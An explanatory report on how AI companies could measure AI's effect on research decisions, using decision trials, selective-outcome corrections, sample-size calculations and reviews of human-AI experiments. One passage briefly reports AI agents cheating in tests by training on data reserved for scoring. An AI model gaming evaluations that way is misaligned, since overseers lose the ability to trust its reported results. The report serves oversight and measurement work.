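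Suppose a committee takes a week to settle the details of a training run and arrives at a plan with an expected net gain of 8 units. An AI system produces a plan worth 7.5 units on the first day. If the chips sit idle while the committee deliberates, and each idle week reduces the gain by 1 unit, the committee's plan is worth 7 units and the AI's plan is the better decision by half a unit. If another job can use the chips that week, waiting loses nothing and the committee's plan is better by half a unit.

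Delay can also change which option is the best anyone could have found. The small test looked 5.4 units better than launching run A immediately, at 13.4 to 8. But if the test takes three weeks and each week of waiting lowers its value by 2 units, its value falls to 7.4, and the team should launch run A without it.

Spetzler and colleagues consider a requirement for a good decision fully met, and stop deliberating over it, once further effort is no longer worth the time or expense. AI can move that point by reducing the time or money that analysis takes. A team that once had time to examine three options might now examine ten. Generating proposals quickly is less useful if checking them is still slow, and Spetzler and colleagues warn that 20 alternatives aren't necessarily better than four, because someone has to analyse and compare them all. If an AI system suggests 20 runs in a minute and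 the team spends a week ruling out 16 of them, the time spent on the decision should include that week.

### The six decisions that AI changed

Suppose the company in the 20-decision example reviews the 6 decisions that AI changed. For each one, it estimates the expected value of the choice made and of the choice the team would have made alone, using only what people could have known at the time. It finds that AI improved 2 of the decisions and worsened 4.

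AI involvement is still 90% and AI influence is still 30%. Both figures would be the same whether AI had improved all six decisions or worsened them.

Counting better and worse choices isn't enough either. If the 2 improvements gained the company 10 units each and the 4 mistakes lost it 2 units each, AI left the company 12 units better off. If the improvements gained 2 units each and the mistakes lost 10, AI left it 36 units worse off. A single decision about the company's largest training run could outweigh all the others.

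The company may also have gained from the 12 decisions in which AI took part without changing the choice, for example if AI saved a week of analysis on each. Any such savings belong in the total, along with the cost of running the AI systems and checking their work.

### Whether poor decisions make automation less extensive

Whether poor decisions make automation "less extensive", as Chan and colleagues warn they might, depends on what happens to the poor work.

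Suppose the company notices three of the four worsened choices before it commits any money, and researchers discard the AI's analysis and redo it by hand. The company then uses the AI's work in only 15 of the 20 decisions, or 75%, although researchers could truthfully report AI involvement in 18. In this case Chan and colleagues are right, and the 90% figure overstates how much of the work AI has taken over.

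If nobody notices and all four runs go ahead, AI has done just as much of the work as if its advice had been excellent, so the extent of automation is the same. Similarly, a telephone menu that sends half its callers to the wrong department is still automated. The company has automated less of the job than it appears only if it hires an operator to redirect those callers.

The second interpretation better fits Chan and colleagues' definition of AI research automation, which sets no minimum standard for the results. They also note that automation could move people towards checking whether experiments have been designed and run correctly. If a researcher spends an hour checking an AI's analysis, the AI has still done the analysis, but a company that counts only the AI's work would miss that hour.

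The distinction between the share of decisions AI makes and how well it makes them matters for oversight. If a company lowered its automation figure whenever AI decided badly, the figure would fall just as the need for oversight rose. Officials might see a drop from 90% to 70% and conclude that people had taken back control, even though AI was making the same share of decisions and making them worse.

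Chan and colleagues propose keeping records of defects in AI-generated work, which could help separate the two cases. For each defect, a company would note whether someone found it during review, after review but before the work went into use, or after the work was in use. If the company also recorded who fixed the defect and how long that took, it could tell how much of the AI's work people had to replace.

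## Testing decision quality in a research organisation

The company that reviewed its six changed decisions had to estimate what each choice was worth. People estimate this badly once they know the outcome, and they can only guess what the rejected options would have produced. A company can get better evidence by planning a test before it makes the decisions.

### A procedure for comparing choices

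Suppose a research team regularly picks one small experiment from a list of proposals and wants to know whether an AI system would pick better ones. The team could run this test for several months:

1. Before each decision, the team logs the available options, their costs and the result that would count as a usable improvement, or hit.
2. The researchers choose an option and forecast each option's chance of a hit, without seeing what the AI system recommends.
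3. The AI system makes its own choice and forecasts from the same information, without seeing the researchers' answers. The team logs these too.
4. If both chose the same experiment, the team runs it. If they chose different ones, a computer selects one of the two at random.
5. The team also runs a random sample of the options that neither side chose.
6. People who don't know who chose each experiment score the results. The company then reports the hit rates for the AI system's choices and the researchers' choices next to its figure for AI involvement.

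The random selection keeps the comparison fair. If the researchers decided when to follow the AI system, they would probably follow it when its suggestion looked strong, which would inflate its hit rate.

The sample of rejected options shows whether anyone is choosing well. Suppose 10% of the chosen experiments are hits. The team also runs 50 of the 500 rejected options, and 4 of them (8%) are hits. The selection process may be adding very little, whoever does the selecting. But 50 experiments give only a rough estimate, and the true hit rate among rejected options could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

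A hit rate measures results, but a sensible choice can still fail, so the company could ask a separate group of reviewers to rate the choices from the log alone, before any results arrive. Someone should first put the proposals into a standard format, because reviewers may recognise an AI system's writing style.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used a similar procedure to test AI agents. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the agents set a threshold for success, forecast whether each experiment would pass it, and ranked the five. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three AI auditors judged the results without knowing which model had proposed each experiment.

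No people proposed or ranked experiments, so the study can't show whether the agents chose better than researchers would have. The auditors also rated each experiment's value after seeing its result, so outcome bias may have affected their ratings. Always running the first proposal on the list did about as well as following the agents' own rankings, which is why a company should include a very simple rule like this in the comparison.

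### Selective outcomes

Most companies have years of records and would rather use those than run a new test. But the records contain results only for the options each company chose.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) had the same problem in comparing an algorithm with judges. Crime data existed only for people the judges had released, so there was no record of what a person jailed by the judge would have done if the algorithm had released them.

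Research records have the same gap. Suppose a company received 300 proposals last year and ran 100 of them, with 10 hits. An AI system then picks the 100 it would have run from the same 300. The company ran 60 of these, and 8 were hits. That 13% hit rate is higher than the company's 10%, so the AI system seems to choose better.

But the 60 are proposals that both the researchers and the AI system chose. The researchers turned down the other 40 on its list, so those have no results. If none of the 40 would have worked, the AI system's list contains 8 hits and is worse than the company's. If 2 would have worked, the lists are equally good. The records don't show how many would have worked.

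Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some people approving more than others. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 proposals to a lenient manager, who runs 80 and gets 10 hits, and another 100 to a strict manager, who runs 50 and gets 7 hits. The AI system then picks 30 of the lenient manager's 80 experiments that it would have dropped. If the remaining 50 include 9 hits, the AI system has done better than the strict manager with the same number of experiments, all of which have real results. The method can't evaluate the 20 proposals that even the lenient manager refused, and an AI system's most unusual ideas may be among them.

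Another approach is to fill in the missing results with experts' judgements in cases where they consistently agree, on the assumption that their agreement comes from expertise (De-Arteaga, 2018). If every experienced researcher would reject a proposal, the company would count it as a failure. This is reasonable for proposals with obvious mistakes but risky for new ideas, because if a whole field is wrong about an idea, the company would penalise an AI system that judged it correctly.

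### A trial with judges

An experiment can get around selective outcomes without running any rejected options. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how, using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

Judges there decided whether arrested people had to deposit money with the court before their release. A formula used age and criminal history to score each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommended for or against cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases and decided without it in the rest.

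The same method works for research proposals. Suppose a company randomly splits 400 proposals into two groups of 200. Managers see an AI system's advice for one group only, and they run 100 proposals from each. They get 20 hits with the advice and 15 without it.

Nobody knows how many good proposals the managers rejected. But because the split was random, each group should have started with about the same number of good proposals, which we can call G. The managers missed G − 20 of them with the advice and G − 15 without it:

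**missed with AI − missed without AI = (G − 20) − (G − 15) = −5**

The number of good proposals, G, cancels out, so the company can estimate that the advice saved 5 good proposals from rejection without knowing G. The advice also reduced the number of failed experiments from 85 to 80. In groups this small, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

One of the method's two further conditions is that the advice affects results only by changing the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. In a company, the engineers who run an experiment shouldn't know whether AI recommended it, because knowing might change how much effort they put in.

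The other condition is that advice on one case doesn't affect the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this more plausible by using only first arrests. It is harder to achieve in research, because a manager who learns a useful rule from the AI system's advice on Monday will still know it on Tuesday, when the advice is hidden. This would make the two groups more alike, so the company would underestimate the benefit of the advice. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other could reduce this problem, but the company would then need many teams.

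The judges' decisions matched the formula's recommendations in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see the recommendations and 75.5% when they could. Seeing them didn't make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. In a decision survey, the court could still have reported that an algorithm was involved and had some influence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the formula would have done alone. No case in the trial had left the decision to the formula, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits on its performance, but these showed that it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. How much this matters depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with wrongly releasing someone without bail. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favoured the judges only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad. A research company has to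 make a similar judgment. If AI advice prevents five wasted experiments but also leads the team to reject one good idea, the advice is worth having only if the idea was worth less than the savings from not running the experiments.

The data were interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. The trial also used a formula with a handful of inputs, which is very different from a current AI system, so its results can't be used to judge whether AI improves research decisions. Its design is useful, especially for companies where AI advises and people decide, because it compares people who have AI advice with people who don't. The six-step procedure instead compares an AI system's choices with people's.

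### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose researchers' choices have a hit rate of 10% and the AI system's have a hit rate of 15%. This difference is large, since the same number of experiments would produce 50% more improvements, but it is still hard to detect.

Researchers usually plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. For two hit rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of experiments needed in each group is:

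**n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, allowing for a difference in either direction, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With hit rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the top of the fraction is about 1.714 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the company needs n = 686 experiments in each group, or 1,372 in total.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Experiments per group | Time needed at 1,000 a year | Time needed at 4 a year |
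|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 686 | 1.4 years | 343 years |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 5 months | About 100 years |
| 10% and 50% | 20 | 2 weeks | 10 years |

A company that runs thousands of small experiments a year can test whether AI advice improves its decisions. For a company that launches four large training runs a year, the same test would take ten years, even if AI advice raised the success rate from 10% to 50%. That is too long, because the models, the staff and the AI system would all change well before the test ended.

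A team needs far fewer experiments if it tests only the decisions on which the AI system and the researchers disagree. Suppose they choose the same experiment half the time, and those shared choices have a hit rate of 10%. For the AI system to reach 15% overall, its choices in the other half must have a hit rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the researchers' choices. Detecting that difference takes 199 experiments in each group, or 398 disagreements, which would come up in about 800 decisions. Testing every decision would take 1,372. If the experiments need few resources, the team can run both choices in every disagreement and finish in about 400 decisions instead of 800, though it would run about the same number of disputed experiments.

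Measuring the size of each improvement, rather than only counting hits, can also reduce the number of experiments needed. But small gains may be noise. The team should first repeat some experiments unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance, then set its threshold for a hit above that variation.

The formula assumes that experiments succeed or fail independently. Experiments from the same project often don't, since they share data, code and a basic idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently AI systems and human experts directed experiments on eight research problems. AI's performance relative to the experts often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, so most of the uncertainty in the averages came from having so few problems. Similarly, 1,372 experiments on one project would be weak evidence about an AI system's choices on the next. A company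 should spread its test over as many projects as it can.

### Substitutes for testing large decisions

A company has to rely on weaker evidence for its largest decisions. It could try the options at a smaller scale, replay past decisions, check forecasts or count reversals, but each of these methods can mislead.

Small versions of a training run use little enough compute to repeat, but the benefit of an idea can change with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. If a rival idea had been 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at both scales, a team that tested only small runs would have chosen the rival and missed a gain more than three times as large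 at the larger scale.

Small tests also tend to be simpler than real research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave participants one chip and a clear score to improve, usually available within ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two AI models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four problems were too few to rule out chance. A company that tests an AI system's choices only where progress is easy to measure may overestimate how well the system would choose elsewhere.

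Replaying past decisions takes even fewer resources. The company gives an AI system the options from an old decision, asks it to choose, and compares its answer with what happened. Wen and colleagues did something similar in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), where AI systems read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which had worked better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a large set of such pairs from public leaderboards and their linked papers.

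The AI system may already know some of the answers from its training. If it saw the results of 40 out of 100 pairs and guesses the rest, it gets all 40 right, plus about 30 of the other 60, and scores about 70% without any research judgment. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished projects, which avoids this problem. Kanke used papers that first appeared within about two months of the test, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep their research problems secret.

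Inside a company, leaks are harder to prevent. The result of an old training run may appear in later code, meeting notes or the settings of every model since. Even a description of the options can reveal the result if it was written afterwards and covers the winning option in more detail. Replays also have selective outcomes, because the company can only check answers about options that it ran.

If the company logs forecasts before the results exist, the results can't leak into them. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where a hit counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose 10 out of 100 experiments will be hits. A forecaster who gives every experiment a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent but doesn't help a team choose between them. A second forecaster gives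 20 of the experiments a 40% chance, and 8 of those are hits, and gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of those are hits. The Brier score improves only to 0.0675, yet a team that could run only 20 experiments would expect 8 hits if it ran the 20 that the second forecaster rated most likely to succeed, and 2 if it chose at random.

Forecast accuracy also favours teams that only run experiments with obvious results, even though they learn little from them. Even a perfect forecaster makes some errors because results vary by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated part of this unavoidable error by repeating 24 experiments nine times each, and a company could do the same before it blames a forecaster.

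Finally, a company could count how often it reverses decisions that involved AI. This is easy to do, but a low rate can mean that nobody is checking. Suppose one team stops 5 of its 20 projects after early tests, while another stops only 1 of its 20 because it never looks at the early results. The first team has the higher reversal rate but probably makes better decisions. Reversals are more informative if the company records the reason for each one and whether the team could have known it at the start.

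### Defects in AI-generated work

Chan and colleagues' metric 9 is the proportion of AI-generated research outputs that contain defects. A company would randomly sample code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how AI monitored training runs. For each defect, the company would record how serious it was, when someone found it and what kind of review the work had received.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this measure as low to moderate. A bug in a program is fairly easy to define, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a scientific analysis is flawed, and the flaw may emerge only long afterwards. Many outputs are also part human and part AI. Existing checks may be better at catching the kinds of mistakes people make than the kinds AI makes, in which case AI's work would appear to have fewer flaws than it does. The rate of detected flaws can also rise because a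 company has started checking more carefully.

The defect rate is more useful alongside the decision survey. Suppose AI involvement in major decisions rises from 60% to 90%, while the defect rate in AI-generated analyses rises from 2% to 6% under the same level of review. More decisions then depend on analysis that is more often wrong.

But the combination still doesn't detect a poor idea that is implemented without errors. Suppose an AI system proposes a new data filter, writes bug-free code, monitors the run properly and correctly reports that the filter didn't help. Anyone who had read the earlier experiments would have expected that result. The survey would record AI involvement and the defect rate would be zero, even though the company had wasted chip time on an experiment it shouldn't have run. The company in the opening example whose hit rate fell from 10% to 6% could report 90% AI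 involvement and no defects.

None of the 14 metrics compares the real decisions a company makes with the alternatives it had. Metrics 1 and 2 can include tests of how well AI picks research ideas, but both use set tasks. Metric 5, on compute efficiency, can't isolate the effect of decisions. Metric 11 covers how well individual researchers perform, with suggested measures such as salary, completed goals or compute budget, but a researcher with a large compute budget could still use it badly.

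A company could close the gap by extending metric 9 to cover decisions. Reviewers would take a random sample of logged decisions and, without seeing the results, mark a decision as defective if a clearly better option was available at the time. Reviewers would disagree about decisions more often than they do about bugs, so the company should report how often two reviewers agree.

### Gaming, cost and confidentiality

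Whoever defines success can change the score without changing the research. In Kanke's study, four sets of agents tested the same idea about the errors a language model makes, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three sets passed because they had required a difference of only 5 percentage points, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A company should therefore have someone outside the team set the thresholds, and use the same ones for the AI system and the researchers.

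Teams can also influence which decisions enter the test. In METR's second trial, developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and research teams might do the same with decisions they care about. A team might also ignore a random selection it dislikes. The company should list every eligible decision before the selection, and count each one under the side that the computer picked, even if the team did something else. Otherwise, the results will include only the cases where teams were willing to follow the random selection.

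An AI system may find shortcuts of its own. Jaffe and Sherburn checked their runs for cheating, and the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. A company should keep the data used for final scoring where the AI system can't access it.

The cost of testing decisions depends mostly on the experiments. Kanke's cost about $3 to $5 each, including the AI agents' work in proposing them, so 1,372 would cost roughly $4,200 to $6,600. People are more expensive. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an attempt at a research problem cost an average of $9,123 with a human expert in charge and $282 with the best AI model. A company that tests its normal decisions avoids most of the expense of human experts because its researchers already make the choices and only have to log them.

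The company also loses money whenever the computer randomly picks the worse option. That loss is small when the two options look about equally good. To avoid large losses, the company can set a limit in advance on the money at risk and exclude any decision where either option would exceed it, as long as it reports how many decisions it excluded. It should never use random selection to decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

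Confidentiality may be the hardest problem. Chan and colleagues consider even the decision survey highly sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. A log of every option, forecast and rejected idea would reveal far more. Kanke could publish all 415 experiments because they had no commercial value, but an AI company would probably show its log only to an outside auditor. The company could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each entry (a short code that changes if the entry does) before the experiment starts, to prove later that nobody has edited the log.

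The published summary could then be short. For example, a company might report that AI had a part in 90% of its major decisions, and that it tested AI's choices in 400 disagreements over small experiments. The 200 experiments that AI chose had a hit rate of 20%, and the 200 that researchers chose had one of 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17). The company should add that it has no comparable test for its large training runs.

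## What experiments show about AI's effect on decisions

Researchers can test AI's effect on decisions by giving people AI advice and seeing whether they choose better, or by letting an AI system choose and comparing its choices with people's. They have run hundreds of experiments on AI advice, mostly outside AI research. Tests of AI's own judgment about AI research are fewer and date mainly from 2025 and 2026. Nearly all of this work concerns small decisions.

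### When AI advice helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

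Vaccaro and colleagues measured these differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the same assumption, the average score for people with AI would beat only about 41% of the better performer's scores.

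For a research company, the gain over people alone is the relevant result for judging whether AI is speeding up research. The loss against whichever does better alone, people or AI, shows that the company might do better still by leaving some decisions entirely to AI or entirely to people.

The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images, combinations did slightly better (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

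Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, which AI can fill in while people supply the insight. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. AI research involves both creation tasks, such as writing a proposal for an experiment, and decision tasks, such as picking one proposal out of ten. AI could therefore improve a team's proposals without helping the team choose among them.

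### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The strongest predictor of whether combining people with an AI system helped was which of them did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for both. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other. The first three rows of the table give the study's results. The other rows come from a calculation that assumes people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's, and that advice makes a difference only when either the person or the AI, but not both, would have been right.

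| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI advice | 69% | 90% |
| Cases per 100 that only AI would get right | 33 | 14 |
| Cases per 100 that only people would get right | 15 | 22 |
| How many of those cases people with advice got right | 29 of 48 | 31 of 36 |

With the hotel reviews, people would have got 33 of the 48 disputed cases right by always accepting the AI system's answer. They got 29 using their own judgment. With the birds, they would have got 14 of the 36 disputed cases right by always accepting its answer and 22 by always ignoring it. They got 31 because they could usually tell when the AI system was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it.

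People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting advice without checking further, as when a team launches a training run because an AI summary left out a failed test. Under-reliance means rejecting good advice, as when a team ignores a correct warning about contaminated data after three false alarms.

A high rate of following AI advice is therefore good in some settings and bad in others. Following the advice every time would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73% for the people judging hotel reviews, but lowered it from 90% to 73% for the people identifying birds. A company can tell which case it resembles only by measuring how well its researchers and its AI system each choose alone.

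A company can also hand over the wrong decisions. Suppose its AI system is better than its researchers at designing experiments but worse at choosing research questions. The company would do better if the AI system designed the experiments and the researchers chose the questions, but its AI involvement figure might be the same if they swapped roles. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

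### Professionals and persuasive advice

The best-known experiment in which AI made professionals less accurate is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and GPT-4. In one task, consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheets alone suggested a wrong answer, so consultants also had to use notes from staff interviews to find the right one.

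About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a short training session. Graders still rated the AI users' recommendations more highly, even when those recommendations were wrong. This is a problem for companies whose managers judge proposals by how well they are argued.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the task because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, and on other tasks the consultants did better work with AI. A current model might well solve the same case. The experiment is still a useful warning because, although no money was at stake, the task resembles a real decision about how to divide money between competing options.

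A trial with current technology suggests that professionals still defer to AI. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to carry out a realistic statistical analysis. The analysis involved choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

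Because the assignment was random, this measures AI influence directly, whereas survey respondents can only guess at it. Suppose each choice had two options and the agent was equally likely to favour either. If the analysts had ignored the agent, their choices would have matched its preference about 50% of the time. A match of 86% means that the agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by an average of 72 percentage points, for example from 14% when the agent opposed it to 86% when the agent favoured it.

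The random assignment also means that the agent's preference carried no information about which option was better. An analyst who always followed it would have chosen no better, on average, than by tossing a coin. Following the agent did no harm if the options were equally good, but it made decisions worse if the analysts would have found the better option alone.

An analyst who goes along with an agent's randomly chosen view 86% of the time is unlikely to catch many of the agent's real mistakes, although in ordinary use the agent's preference isn't random and may be well worth following. The choices were small and within a single analysis, but a research team might rely on such an analysis to decide whether to launch a much larger run.

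### Newer experiments with generative AI

The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review.

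The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

In the earlier review, people did no better when the AI explained its advice, but in the newer studies explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing a task between people and AI was also associated with better results on both comparisons. AI alone now clearly outperformed people alone in decision tasks, while the two were about equal in creation tasks. These are only associations, and the experiments that divided the task may also have differed from the others in other ways.

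The review has weaknesses that matter when applying it to AI research. Its results varied enormously between experiments, and it pools gains in speed with gains in accuracy and creativity. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many will have tested models that are now a year or more out of date. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the authors themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

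METR has run a small experiment closer to AI research, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant worked on the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, so nobody could withhold tasks as developers had in METR's earlier trial. Each participant had eight hours and used either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

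This compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helped compared with using no AI. It also leaves out the choice of what to work on. In a real company, someone would first have to decide whether a faster fine-tuning program was worth spending eight hours on.

### Predicting which idea will work better

If AI is better than researchers at choosing experiments, a company may gain by leaving more choices to it. Wen and colleagues tested one part of this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by asking AI systems to pick the better of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

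Wen and colleagues trained a model on thousands of earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 77% of the time. Mid-2025 models without this training did no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers. On a subset of pairs about language processing, the trained model scored 64.4% and a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9%. On unpublished ideas, the trained model scored 63.6%.

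The experts' score suggests that researchers may have little idea which of two plausible methods will work better. If so, AI doesn't need to be very good at predicting this to be useful. A team that can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 64 times with the trained system, compared with 50 by guessing.

That gain may not carry over to a company's own choices. Most of the pairs came from published papers, and researchers seldom publish ideas that fail completely. A team choosing between proposals also has to reject those that won't work at all. An experienced person may find that easier than ranking two good ones. The choices in the test were between methods on standard benchmarks, and these are small decisions for a large AI company.

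The skill seems to extend beyond a single dataset. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that models trained for the study could apply what they had learned to the unfamiliar topics in Wen and colleagues' private test set.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

An AI system can also influence decisions by supplying the ideas. In earlier studies, experts sometimes rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ideas also led to better research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, written by either an expert or an AI system. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared their scores with those the same ideas had received before they were carried out.

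The AI system started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research projects develop, reports the following changes in average scores after people carried out the ideas.

| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
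| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was small enough to be due to chance. A manager who had funded the ideas with the highest initial scores would have favoured the AI system's ideas without getting more effective ones.

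Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the people carrying out the projects had changed the ideas for the worse. They attributed the drop to the ideas themselves and to how people judge them. Someone reviewing a proposal has to guess whether it will work, while someone reviewing a finished project can look at the results and tends to be stricter about the experiments.

This is a problem for any company that has reviewers rate decisions before the results arrive. Rating early protects against outcome bias, but reviewers may consistently overrate AI proposals that read well. The company could correct for this by carrying out a random sample of AI and human proposals and measuring how far each group's scores fall once the results are in. If AI proposals usually lose almost two points and human ones lose half a point, reviewers should discount future AI proposals accordingly.

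The AI ideas came from a 2024 system, so the size of the gap probably doesn't apply to current models. The projects were also small enough for one researcher to complete. But the study is unusual because people carried out ideas from both sources, which avoids the problem of selective outcomes.

### Designing experiments for a set problem

Current models do much better when someone else has already chosen the problem. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, a model receives a research problem and decides which experiment to run. A separate coding agent writes the code and reports the result. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model can't score well merely by being a good programmer. The model interprets the result and chooses the next experiment, continuing until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

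Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. They tested 20 models and recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each of the eight problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it used chip time more efficiently than the best expert on each problem.

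The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked at the final scores instead, they found no such change. Those scores doubled about every 14.6 months.

Both trends can be correct. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to reach 60 points on a problem where further gains are hard to find. A model that reaches 60 points in 5 hours has a multiplier of 4, but if it then gains 3 more points in its remaining 35 hours, it finishes at 63. A company that only needs to reach a known standard would save a lot of compute with this model, while one trying to beat the best existing result would benefit much less.

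The decisions in TasteVal are also far smaller than the largest ones a company makes. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, or 540,000 times the TasteVal budget. Someone planning such a run can't try one version, check its score and then try 20 more.

### Choosing what to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn include the ability to pick interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but TasteVal does not test this. Other tests from 2026 suggest current models are weaker at it.

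*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. They estimated that a human researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 chose it in 60%.

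With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The score also measures agreement with the researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model that spotted a good idea the researchers had wrongly dismissed would lose a point. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting results, so agreement with experts may be a poor guide to which research will succeed. It may be a better guide to which research is important, a question that an experiment can't settle.

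Baig and colleagues point out that choosing a poor direction can waste a lot of time and resources. This test is therefore more relevant to high-stakes decisions than a test about the settings of a single experiment, although each pair involved only a proposal for one project.

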